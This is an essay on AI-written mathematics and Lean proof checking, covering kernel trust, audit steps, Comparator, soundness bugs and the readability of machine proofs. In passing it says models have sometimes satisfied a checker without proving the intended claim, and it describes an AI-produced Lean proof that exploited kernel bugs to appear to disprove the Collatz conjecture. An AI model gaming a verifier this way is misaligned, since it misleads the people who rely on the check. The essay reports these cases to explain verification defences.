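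Simon Colton's program HR, from the late 1990s, scored concepts on properties such as how many examples they have and how complicated their definitions are. It invented the class of numbers that are divisible by their number of divisors. For example, 9 has three divisors (1, 3 and 9), and 3 divides 9. Every odd number of this kind is a square, because its number of divisors must be odd and only squares have an odd number of divisors. Scoring concepts this way can lead to pleasant facts, but the scores are weak evidence of whether mathematicians will care.

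After a 2023 workshop, Yang-Hui He and others half-jokingly proposed a stricter standard, the "Birch Test", named after the mathematician Bryan Birch. It requires an AI system to generate a conjecture without human help. People must be able to state the conjecture precisely, and it must be hard and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. In 2026, He wrote that no major conjecture had passed.

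Yang-Hui He counts several near misses. One system helped find new relations between properties of knots, but he judged the result not hard enough because the researchers could prove the relations themselves. He and his colleagues also discovered patterns called murmurations in data about elliptic curves. Number theorists are still working on these patterns, but people had guided the discovery.

The test seems too strict in failing a conjecture because the people who proposed it could prove it, since an important result can have an easy proof. It also depends on how mathematicians respond over months or years, so it would be little use as a training reward. Tao has similarly said that judging AI-generated conjectures still depends on human experts and the test of time. De Moura replies that Lean automates the validation, but Lean can confirm only that a theorem is true.

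Experts can judge importance before anyone has an answer. Epoch AI's FrontierMath has a set of open problems that their proposers and referees graded in advance. He gives the results for autumn 2026:

| Grade | Solved | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 6 | 22 |
| Solid result | 2 | 18 |
| Major advance | 1 | 6 |
| Breakthrough | 1 | 3 |

AI systems solved five of the ten problems on their own, and people working with AI solved the other five. About 500 mathematicians and physicists met in five cities to write these problems, and the organisers accepted around fifty. People could not grade lemmas that way as fast as the Fermat agents produced them.

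## Checking a formal proof

The agents that translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean sometimes approved false lemmas. A mathematician can still have good reason to believe the result, because Lean's kernel had to accept the whole proof. Only the kernel can accept a proof, and it checks proofs the same way whether a person, a tactic or a language model wrote them.

### What the kernel receives

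A program can search for a proof by any method, but it has to finish with a *proof object*, a complete record of the derivation in Lean's basic language. Take the earlier theorem that "A and B" implies "B and A". Someone could prove it with the single word `tauto`, a Mathlib tactic for simple logic. The kernel never sees that word. It receives a proof object such as this:

```
fun A B h => And.intro h.right h.left
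```

Like the three-line proof given earlier, this object puts the right half of h before the left half. The kernel computes that the object proves "B and A", which matches the theorem's statement, so it accepts the proof. If a bug in the tactic had put the left half first, the kernel would have computed "A and B" and rejected the proof.

The kernel checks longer proofs the same way. When a proof uses a lemma, the kernel confirms that it has already accepted the lemma and that the proof supplies everything the lemma requires. It also does calculations, for example to confirm that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same number. It checks definitions too, because a bad definition can make false statements provable, just as a false axiom can. If Lean let someone define a whole number n as n + 1, subtracting n from both sides would give 0 = 1.

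Mistakes in the search therefore slow the work but don't make the result unreliable. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026) uses Python programs to look for infinite counterexamples to implications between laws. These programs may miss a counterexample or write a file that Lean rejects, but they can't make the kernel accept a false theorem. Rocq has the same design. A reply in the forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* points out that nobody has ever had to trust Rocq's tactics, as long as they don't corrupt the computer's memory.

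Because Lean stores proof objects, a different program can check them later. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, contrasts this with Isabelle's design, in which only the kernel's own functions can create a theorem. The kernel checks each step as it happens, so it doesn't need to keep a record. This saves memory, but an outside program can't check the proof unless the system also records it.

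### How much one has to trust

A kernel should be small because people have to be able to examine it. The core of one Lean checker written in Rust has over 1,000 lines, or over 5,000 with the modules it imports, according to the blog post *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*. An expert can read that much code, and its length doesn't depend on the length of the proof.

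Even a 5,000-line proof checker can contain mistakes. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* cites a study that found about one security bug per 3,000 lines in early web browsers that could run Java programs. At that rate, a 5,000-line checker would have one or two. The paper's own checker, which tests whether programs are safe to run, uses no libraries and is small enough for people to examine in machine language, so they don't have to trust a compiler.

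Lean users have to trust the compiler that turned the source code of Lean's kernel into a working program. They also rely on the operating system, the hardware and the consistency of Lean's logic.

Lean lets authors define their own notation, so a formula on the screen may not mean what it appears to mean. Some outside checkers can print a theorem's statement without that notation.

### The audit

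How thoroughly a proof needs checking depends on where it came from. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, calls an attempt "honest" if its author wants a valid proof, even if the code has bugs. It calls code "malicious" if it goes out of its way to mislead the user or exploit a bug, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. This caution is reasonable because models have sometimes satisfied a checker without proving the intended claim.

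A full audit has five steps:

1. Build the project from a clean copy of its source files, with the same versions of Lean and Mathlib that the author used.
2. List the axioms that the theorem depends on and compare them with Lean's three standard ones.
3. Look for unfinished steps.
4. Compare the statement with a reference file that someone else wrote.
5. Export the proof and run it through checkers written by other people.

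**Rebuilding** a project shows that the published files produce the theorem. In the editor, Lean puts two blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, but a reader who has only a screenshot can't tell what code produced them. Building a project also runs the author's tactics, which can do anything a program can, including damage the system. So it is safer to build an unknown project in a *sandbox*, which limits what the code can access.

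After the build, a tool called lean4checker can run the stored proofs through the kernel again. This catches theorems that a faulty or malicious tactic added without a kernel check. It doesn't protect against stored files that an attacker has corrupted.

**The axiom list** comes from the command `#print axioms`. Most proofs in Mathlib use some or all of these three:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
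- `Classical.choice` picks a member from any collection that isn't empty.
- `Quot.sound` makes objects equal once one has decided to treat them as the same, like the fractions 1/2 and 2/4.

Any other name on the list needs an explanation. It may be a theorem the author assumed, like the two in Aleph Prover's version of the unit distance counterexample. In the discussion thread *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) accepts that an author may have to assume an earlier result too hard to verify in Lean, but he thinks every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

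A proof that relies on compiled code depends on additional axioms. The kernel is slow at large calculations, so Lean can run them as ordinary compiled programs and accept the answers as axioms. *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) lists the three standard axioms and 1,215 more, one for each such calculation.

*The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) proves that 23 is the smallest number of multiplications needed to multiply two 3 × 3 matrices when all entries are 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Compiled code did the calculations 100 to 1,000 times faster than Lean's kernel, but Lean doesn't check that the compiled code matches the definitions in the proof. In a toy example with out-of-date compiled code, Lean accepted a proof of a contradiction. The paper therefore gives a second proof in which the kernel does every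 calculation.

Authors who need compiled code can at least say exactly what they trust. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) lists the trusted parts: Lean's kernel, its compiler and interpreter, 25 compiled checkers, two results from earlier papers and the four short definitions in the main statement. When the company Harmonic published olympiad proofs that used compiled calculations in 2025, Kim Morrison reviewed each use by hand and, according to the thread that Rute started, concluded that they were fine but a bit scary.

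**Unfinished steps** also show up in the axiom list. Lean treats the placeholder `sorry` as an axiom called `sorryAx`, which the list includes even if the gap is in a lemma several files away. The blue check marks can miss such a gap because each one covers only the theorem beside it, not the imported lemmas that the theorem uses. Searching the files for `sorry` is a useful extra check, although it also finds gaps in lemmas that the theorem doesn't use.

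### Comparing the statement

These checks can all pass even if the author has proved a different theorem from the one intended. Lean FRO developed *Comparator* to address this when judging machine-written proofs in a series of mathematics competitions. Someone other than the solver writes a *challenge file* containing the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The solver submits a file with the same theorem and a real proof.

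Comparator builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results to a format that other programs can read. It then checks that the two statements, and every definition they use, are the same. If the solver's file had its own definition of "prime", for example, the comparison would fail. Comparator also rejects any axiom that isn't on a list of permitted ones, then has the kernel check the whole proof.

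The challenge file has to exist before anyone compiles the solver's code, since that code could otherwise alter it. Someone also has to check that the challenge file states the right claim, which Comparator can't do.

Some challenges leave a definition for the solver to fill in. A solver asked for a number greater than 37 can reasonably answer 38, but one asked for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis could answer with the hypothesis itself, which is correct but useless. Comparator's documentation therefore requires an additional check of filled-in definitions, for instance by a person.

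In December 2025 Rute described Comparator as a beta version at best and wasn't sure anyone used it. By the following summer, Lean FRO accepted solutions to its public leaderboard only if they passed Comparator's checks. In the thread that Rute started, Elliot Glazer had imagined a website called didiprovetheriemannhypothesis.com, where visitors could paste a proof into a single box and see either congratulations or the first problem with the submission.

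### Checkers written by other people

A second checker can catch mistakes in the first. Slides from Lean (2026) list four checkers, called kernels, including the official one, written in C++, and nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Anyone can write another and submit it to a public test site, Lean Kernel Arena. The site's downloadable test suite has 140 valid proofs and 97 invalid ones, and leaves out the largest tests.

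According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"*, version 4.35.0 of the official kernel rejects all 97 invalid proofs and accepts all 150 valid ones in the full collection. This is reassuring, but developers can fix a kernel until it passes a public test, and the kernel may still fail on a kind of mistake the test doesn't include.

A second checker may not be fully independent of the first. lean4lean, which is written in Lean, follows the C++ kernel's design so closely that it probably shares some of its bugs, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*. It rejects all the invalid proofs but fails to accept seven valid ones, which is a much safer mistake for a checker than accepting an invalid one.

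Rechecking a proof takes little time compared with writing it. Lean's official kernel checks all of Mathlib in about 34 minutes, and nanoda, an outside checker, does it in 16. But outside checkers can't repeat calculations that used compiled code, because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

### A published audit

Chudnovsky (2026), in *Linear Forms in Logarithms of Rational Numbers*, gives a good example of what to publish with a Lean proof. The theorem limits how close certain sums of logarithms, multiplied by whole numbers, can come to 0. Chudnovsky developed and formalised the proof with Claude, and an appendix sets out what Lean checked:

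- The exact versions are Lean 4.34.1 and one particular snapshot of Mathlib.
- A build from a clean copy on November 22, 2026 completed 5,976 jobs without errors.
- Sixteen statements, including the main theorem, depend on only the three standard axioms.
- The paper's 68 new main files contain no `sorry`, no added axioms and no compiled calculations.

The appendix also includes the formal statement and its definitions, so readers can compare them with the theorem in the paper. Chudnovsky says which remarks have no formal proof, such as the claim that the exponent in the theorem is the best possible. He also says that he downloaded a compiled copy of Mathlib instead of building it himself. This is common and saves a lot of time, but it requires trusting that nobody has altered the copy.

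Another program found that the main theorem depends on 11,159 definitions and theorems within the project. About 77% of them are in files based on proofs that OpenAI had published, so a reader who looked only at the new files would see a small part of the argument.

Chudnovsky doesn't report comparing his statement of the theorem with someone else's, or running the proof through an outside checker. Readers would have to do both themselves, and he provides the files and commands they need to start.

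### Bugs in 2025 and 2026

A *soundness bug* lets a kernel accept a proof of a false statement, and one such bug can make every statement provable. Bolan and colleagues call these bugs rare "but not entirely non-existent".

In May 2025 Mario Carneiro found a bug in Lean's kernel while he was developing lean4lean, and the developers fixed it. People have since found several more with the help of language models.

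Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding a bug that the developers fixed on July 22, 2026. Exploiting it required running code in the same process as the kernel, which already allowed simpler ways to cheat. The bug did not affect Comparator, because Comparator checks the exported proof separately.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Lothar Collatz conjectured that you eventually reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1. Starting from 3, for example, gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar had used AI to produce a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof had no unfinished steps, and the kernel accepted it.

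Lean's kernel had skipped a check on one kind of definition. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short contradiction and reported it, and the developers proposed a fix within an hour. *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) warns that someone could exploit this bug even with Comparator.

Kumar's proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda. Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs before Gopinathan reported Lean's. According to Lean's account of the incident, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

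If two checkers each accept one invalid proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one invalid proof in a million. This calculation applies to accidental errors, but it fails if someone builds a proof to exploit a bug in each checker. A second checker still makes that much harder, particularly if both are up to date.

The developers then looked for similar problems. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated August 10, describes fixes for five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth change that addresses a possible problem. Two of the five bugs could affect people who used Comparator without an outside checker.

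*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), published in September by the security company Trail of Bits, describes another bug in Lean. The company's researchers found it while testing a new code-review method with GPT-5.6. The bug was in Lean's compiled code for handling text, not in the kernel, so people can detect the false proof by checking its list of axioms, even though the editor shows the usual blue check marks.

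Proof assistants other than Lean have such problems too. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post responding to the Collatz incident on his blog Machine Logic, Lawrence Paulson notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems. He adds that a monstrous new one could turn up tomorrow.

None of these accounts reports an accepted theorem that turned out to be false. The false proofs were demonstrations, and triggering the Collatz bug required sending an unusual definition directly to the kernel, which ordinary proofs don't do. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* shows that about a dozen checkers, including the repaired official kernel, accept all of Mathlib. That is strong evidence that Mathlib's proofs are correct, but much weaker evidence for a large AI-written proof that only one old version of Lean has checked.

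### Is it circular for a machine to check a machine?

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says that having one computer check another's work "sounds worryingly circular".

If Claude had graded its own proof, the check would have been close to circular, since whatever led it to make a mistake could also lead it to overlook one. Lean's kernel applies fixed rules that people chose and can read, rather than predicting text, and it would reject an invalid step however convincing it looked. Hindustan Times also points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. But the Collatz incident shows that how unlikely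 this is depends on who wrote the proof.

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) separates two questions. The first is whether the file contains a derivation in the stated formal system. A machine can check this, and a sceptic can run a different checker or write one. The second, faithfulness, is whether the derivation proves the theorem people have in mind. A human reader still has to judge that.

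Believing the theorem requires answering both questions, but neither answer depends on trusting whoever found the proof. Someone who distrusts Claude completely could still accept its proof after checking the statement and running a kernel on the proof.

Pollack hoped to make believing a formal proof no harder, philosophically, than believing a proof in a journal. He admitted that he had not entirely succeeded, because he thought machine checking depends on knowledge of the physical world in a way that informal mathematics does not. We have to believe that the computer executed its program correctly. In a later mailing-list exchange with Makarius (2016) and others, he said that software on real hardware can't give absolute certainty, but that independent checks increase confidence.

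The contrast with informal mathematics seems weaker for long proofs, because trusting them also depends on facts about the physical world. A reader on page 150 relies on having read page 20 correctly, and most mathematicians who cite a theorem with a long proof rely on referees who may have been tired. It is also much easier to rerun a checker on another computer than to find another referee.

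## Why checked proofs are hard to read

Running a second checker can make someone surer that a theorem is true, but it doesn't help them see why. People who try to read machine-written proofs often give up. In August 2026 Youness Lamzouri, a mathematician at the University of Lorraine, stopped after two hours of reading a paper by Claude about a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. He thought Claude's paper had some merit but found it too complicated. Formal proofs are usually even harder to read than a prose paper like this one, for several reasons.

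### What gets in a reader's way

Length is the most obvious reason checked proofs are hard to read, though people can cope with a long proof if they can read an outline and look up the parts they doubt. At ten seconds a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, someone would need about 18 years to read the 13 million lines of the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Some SAT solver certificates are even longer, such as the 200-terabyte one for the Pythagorean triples problem.

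Steps can also be too small to express an idea. Five of the nine equations in the formal proof about groups only moved brackets. A reader could check all nine without noticing the idea about inverses that explains the theorem.

Tactics can cause the opposite problem by making a step too large. In an example from de Moura's talk, three numbers add up to 3, their squares to 5 and their cubes to 7. The tactic `grind` proves that their fourth powers add up to 9, and the whole proof in the file is the word `grind`.

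A reader who sees only `grind` doesn't learn why the fourth powers add up to 9 or how to find the sums of higher powers. A person could explain both by noting that all three numbers satisfy t³ = 3t² − 2t − 2/3. Multiplying by t gives t⁴ = 3t³ − 2t² − (2/3)t, and adding this up for the three numbers gives 3 × 7 − 2 × 5 − (2/3) × 3 = 9. The same method gives 29/3 for the fifth powers and works for every higher power.

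Many machine-written proofs also lack useful named concepts. Without the word "prime", the claim that there are infinitely many primes becomes "for every n there is a larger number p, greater than 1, such that whenever p = ab, either a or b is 1". A proof that never introduces the word has to spell out what a prime is each time it mentions one.

Even with good definitions, a formal proof may not mark which step matters. An author writing in prose can say that the key idea is to look at n! + 1. In Claude's Lean proof that there are infinitely many primes, the main argument introduces that number in a line confirming that it is at least 2, and the line looks like all the others. AI proofs written in prose can have a similar problem. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying of the first set of First Proof questions that the main ideas are usually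 identifiable in human solutions but often completely unclear in AI ones.

Finally, a proof usually leaves out its author's failed attempts. In Lean Zulip's *Discussion* (2025), a thread about AI-written proofs, Terence Tao wrote that people gain insight from such attempts, and that some of that insight reaches the reader indirectly, for example through the notation or the order of the argument. He called this a "penumbra" around the proof, which a machine-generated proof can lack even if it passes every test.

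Eric Vergo replied that a language model working with Lean leaves a record of every attempt, error and change of strategy, whereas people forget and wipe their blackboards. Tao agreed that such records can be valuable. In using AlphaEvolve, which improves candidate solutions over many rounds, he had found the intermediate attempts in some ways more interesting than the final results. Timothy Chow pointed out that including every misstep can make an argument harder to follow. So the material for a penumbra often exists, but the developer has to be willing to release it, and somebody has to select the useful parts.

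### How much definitions and lemmas can save

Better writing would fix some of these problems. But logicians have also studied how long a proof has to be, whoever writes it.

If n + 1 pigeons sit in n holes, at least two must share a hole. To prove this for a particular n with a SAT solver, one assumes the opposite, that every pigeon has a hole and no two share. With 5 pigeons and 4 holes, this assumption takes 20 true-or-false variables and 45 constraints to write down. In 1985 Armin Haken showed that the length of the shortest resolution proof that these constraints contradict each other grows exponentially with n.

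Resolution can combine clauses but can't define anything new. Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that about n⁴ steps are enough to prove the pigeonhole principle if definitions are allowed. His definition turns a supposed arrangement of 5 pigeons in 4 holes, with no sharing, into a smaller one. Pigeon 5 and hole 4 are removed, and if another pigeon was in hole 4, it moves to the hole that pigeon 5 left. This leaves 4 pigeons in 3 holes, still without sharing. Repeating the process ends with 2 pigeons in 1 hole without sharing, which is impossible.

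In symbols, "pigeon i is now in hole j" means "pigeon i was in hole j, or pigeon i was in hole 4 and pigeon 5 was in hole j". This is easy to write down, but someone has to think of it. The saving is enormous when n is large. For n = 100, n⁴ is 100 million, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. (Haken's theorem guarantees slower growth than 2ⁿ, but any exponential eventually overtakes n⁴.)

Lemmas can shorten a proof even more. Suppose a property holds for 0, and whenever it holds for x it also holds for x + 1. Applying this rule 1,048,576 times proves the property for 1,048,576. It takes far fewer steps to prove a lemma that goes from x to x + 2, use it twice to prove a lemma that goes from x to x + 4, and keep doubling. Twenty lemmas are enough, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

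Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that one can remove the lemmas from any proof in first-order logic. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found sequences of theorems that have fairly short proofs with lemmas, but whose shortest proofs without lemmas grow in length like 2, 2² = 4, 2⁴ = 16, 2¹⁶ = 65,536 and then 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which has 19,729 digits. Each term is 2 raised to the power of the previous one, so the lengths eventually exceed any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

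Some proofs stay long even with the best definitions and lemmas, unless one adds axioms. Gödel announced a theorem to this effect, now called his speed-up theorem, in 1936. Using his methods, one can write a statement in the language of set theory that means "this statement has no proof in ZFC with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols".

If ZFC is consistent, the statement "This statement has no ZFC proof with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols" is true. If it had such a proof, it would be false, and ZFC could prove it false by checking that proof, so ZFC would be inconsistent. ZFC can prove the statement by going through all the shorter strings one by one, but every ZFC proof of it has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If we add the axiom that ZFC is consistent, the argument in this paragraph becomes a short proof.

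No choice of axioms avoids long proofs entirely. If one could calculate a limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof from the length of the theorem, a program could decide whether any statement is a theorem by testing every string up to that limit. No such program exists for systems with enough arithmetic, so all of these systems have short theorems with gigantic proofs.

Good concepts can therefore shorten some proofs enormously, but no method can shorten them all. We can't tell from the mathematics whether a particular AI-written proof can be shortened this way, but at least some seem much longer than necessary. OpenAI's paper on a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis had 49 pages, and a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise the argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante.

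### The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians were already arguing about unreadable proofs in the 1970s. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours.

To prove the four colour theorem, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken supposed that some map needs five colours and took one with as few countries as possible. They then showed that every such map must contain at least one of more than 1,400 arrangements of countries. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that one could replace it with a smaller one, colour the resulting map with four colours, and turn that colouring into a four-colouring of the original map. This contradicts the assumption that the original needs five. A person can follow this argument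 in a few minutes, but checking all of the arrangements took over 1,000 hours of computer time.

In a 1979 paper, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. He thought a proof should be *surveyable*, meaning that a person can check it from beginning to end. Nobody could do that with this proof, so anyone who accepted the theorem was partly relying on a computer experiment.

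Tymoczko imagined a group of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. At first Simon gives ordinary proofs. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long to write down, and says he has checked them himself. The other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, even though we have better reasons to trust computers.

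Paul Teller replied in 1980 that we want proofs to be surveyable because that helps us check them. He argued that computers give us another way to check proofs, so the concept of proof need not change. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that year that ordinary proofs also depend on experience, for example when someone trusts a long calculation done by hand.

These replies seem convincing on the question of what we can know. They are also stronger today, because proof assistants check the reasoning as well as the calculations. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that proofs of the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture have passed a complete formal check. The Martians had to take Simon's word, but anyone can check these proofs by running a proof assistant's kernel.

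Formal checking doesn't make a proof easier to take in as a whole. Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture required checking thousands of arrangements of neighbouring spheres and solving about 100,000 optimisation problems by computer. The referees said they were 99% certain that it was correct. Hales's team removed the remaining doubt with a formal check, finished in 2014, but the explanation of why no packing is denser than the grocer's pile of oranges remained just as long.

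### When a proof explains

The philosopher Mark Steiner suggested in 1978 that a proof explains a theorem if it depends on a characteristic property of something the theorem mentions. Changing that thing, while keeping the idea of the proof, should then produce a related theorem.

No fraction a/b has a square equal to 2. If one did, then a² = 2b². Every prime occurs an even number of times in the factorisation of a square, so 2 would occur an even number of times on the left and an odd number of times on the right, which is impossible. The same proof works for 3 and 5. It fails for 4, whose square root is a fraction, because 4 contains two 2s, so 2 occurs an even number of times on both sides. A reader can therefore also tell from the proof which numbers the theorem applies to.

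Michael Resnik and David Kushner gave a counterexample in 1987. The intermediate value theorem implies that a continuous function that is negative at 0 and positive at 1 equals 0 somewhere in between. To prove this, let c be the smallest number beyond which the function has no negative values. If the function were negative at c, it would still be negative slightly beyond c, contradicting the choice of c. If it were positive at c, it would already be positive slightly before c, so c would not be the smallest such number. The function is therefore 0 at c.

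A reader who understands this proof will probably not still wonder why the theorem is true. Yet the theorem is about every continuous function, so it contains no particular object, like the number 2, to replace. One could defend Steiner's test by pointing out that the proof depends on the number line having no gaps. If the line contained only fractions, x² − 2 would change sign between 1 and 2 without ever being 0. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the test depend heavily on who chooses what to vary.

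William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, cared less about defining explanation than about whether people understood. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he wrote that the controversy over the four-colour theorem reflected people's desire to understand the proof and had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth. In a later comment that Bessis quotes, he wrote, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

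In the 1970s, Thurston proved a series of strong results about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers) faster than other people could absorb them. His papers assumed a lot of background that readers didn't have, and within a few years mathematicians were leaving the subject, although he believed there was plenty left to do. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining his way of thinking, and that subject grew.

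### The sphere-packing code

A similar conflict arose in 2026 over a theorem that nobody doubted. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska had found the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions, which fills about 25% of the space. Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, started formalising the proof with her in 2024. According to the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*, he hoped to learn the mathematics from the person who discovered it.

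Viazovska wrote the first *blueprint*, a detailed plan in ordinary mathematical language, and volunteers joined the project. In late 2025, the company Math, Inc. contributed some proofs by its AI system Gauss, then stopped. On January 30, 2026, the company's chief executive met Hariharan and told him that Gauss had finished the whole proof.

*Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gauss's work on the 8-dimensional proof took five days. The project grew from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, then shrank to 60,000 after a clean-up. Gauss then formalised Viazovska's 24-dimensional result in two weeks. AIhub's *Maryna Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) puts the length of that formalisation at over 200,000 lines, while Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American it was around 120,000.

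The maintainers checked the definitions and axioms of the eight-dimensional proof and accepted that it was correct, but they were less happy with how it was written. Hariharan and colleagues found proofs that were hundreds of lines long, and separate proofs of trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2. Gauss often repeated a pattern where a person would have written one reusable lemma. It also proved special cases of theorems already in Mathlib.

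In Lean Zulip's *Discussion for Autoformalization* (2026), Chris Birkbeck, one of the project's leaders, said people had written all the key definitions. Another AI program counted 161 new definitions in Gauss's code, most of them very basic, such as the set of complex numbers with positive real part. Hardly any came with an *API*, the basic lemmas that let people use a definition without going back to what it stands for. Kevin Buzzard thought such definitions in some sense make life worse, though they might help with organisation. The one exception Birkbeck found was a less general version of a definition already in Mathlib.

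The history of the work was missing too. Poiroux shared the version of the project that Gauss had started from but said he couldn't share the intermediate versions.

In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), Jeremy Avigad calls the formalization on its own "close to worthless", because nobody had doubted the theorem. The volunteers had wanted to understand the proof better and to build a library for later work. Avigad supervises Hariharan's doctorate and directs an institute that promotes these technologies, so his criticism is unlikely to come from hostility to them.

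There is still a good case for what Gauss did, because it handled a difficult integral that had held the team up for months. The maintainers themselves called the code extremely impressive for its scale, sophistication and quality. In Live Science's *AI just verified a proof that earned one of math's most prestigious prizes*, the mathematician Kit Yates argues that no team of referees could have checked the results in such detail, and that such tools can free mathematicians to concentrate on strategy.

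"Close to worthless" therefore seems too harsh. Once a complete proof exists, people can rewrite any part of it and have Lean confirm immediately that the whole still works. But someone has to want to do the rewriting, and they can no longer get credit for being first. In Category Theory Zulip's *AI and formalization* (2026), John Baez quotes a warning from Patrick Massot, an expert on formalization, that AI companies would turn the area into a "giant radioactive wasteland". Massot advised young people to choose less prominent projects. If they do, this would repeat what happened to foliations, though for a different reason.

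The outcome so far is better than Massot predicted. Math, Inc. agreed to share the credit and help improve the code, and Poiroux admitted that the company hadn't fully considered the consequences. David Renshaw, another contributor, suggested that experts write commentaries on the proof, as chess players did for the games of the program AlphaZero.

### What mathematicians got from proving theorems

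David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, thinks the sphere-packing dispute is part of a larger problem. Mathematicians have always given the most credit for proving hard theorems, even though they often learn more from the new concepts in the proofs. This worked well enough because hardly anyone could solve a famous problem without inventing such concepts, so a proof was good evidence of a new idea.

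Bessis became known for proving a conjecture about reflection groups, but he thinks his best work was a pair of definitions, one of which made the proof possible. If a program can prove a theorem without producing any definition worth keeping, the proof no longer shows that anyone has had a good idea. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into a part that people can understand, such as Mathlib, and a part he calls "Mathslop", correct results whose proofs nobody has ever understood.

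Before the events of November 2026, he also imagined an AI company proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2 million lines of Lean, though he didn't expect exactly that to happen. The actual proof was more than eight times as long.

Bessis's argument is strongest on incentives. His claim that AI systems have almost no ability to turn one-off proofs into good library mathematics is weaker. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing* (2026) reports that Gauss cut its own code from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000. Deleting repetition is much easier than inventing a good concept, but it is a first step. Bessis also accepts that machines may eventually do this work better than people.

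Tao made a related argument in a lecture at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) on October 9, 2026. According to The Indian Express, he compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore but aren't their destination. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach mathematicians more than the final answer. A tool that reaches the answer too quickly may leave other approaches unexplored, so he said that continuing to optimise blindly for problem-solving alone was "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics".

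In an earlier lecture, Tao divided mathematical work into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, absorbing it as a community, and building it into theory and teaching. According to Superinteressante, he thinks AI and Lean speed up the first two stages but can't manage the other three on their own. If so, proofs that have been verified but not explained will pile up.

One can accept much of this and still want the answers. Once people know a theorem is true, they know that looking for a better proof isn't a waste of time. A bad proof may also contain a good idea that someone can extract, as Radziwiłł seems to have done. Tao's warning applies most clearly when nobody goes back to look for either.

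### Finding one's way around a formal proof

De Moura, who designed Lean, also thinks comprehension is the real bottleneck in mathematics. But he sees formal proofs as part of the solution and claims they are easier to read than papers.

A reader who forgets what a symbol means in a paper has to search earlier pages and may find only a rough definition. In Lean, one click opens the exact definition, and another can show which results a theorem depends on. Readers can also skip the proof of a lemma with little risk, because the kernel has checked it. They can change something and see which parts of the code stop working. When Tao reduced a constant in a formalised theorem from 12 to 11, about 90% of the code still worked.

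De Moura's best example comes from the mathematician Peter Scholze. In 2020, Scholze asked the Lean community to check a theorem. Its proof had obsessed him for much of the previous year, and he still had small doubts about it. Johan Commelin led a team that verified the proof with only minor corrections and simplified it. Scholze said Lean had helped him navigate "the thick jungle that this proof is". His gain in understanding is hard to dismiss because he had found the proof himself.

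De Moura also answers the problem of hidden reasoning by pointing to `grind`'s interactive mode, which lets people go through its work step by step. In April 2026, Lean's developers released a tool for drawing maps of large projects, partly because nobody can otherwise see how 200,000 machine-written lines fit together.

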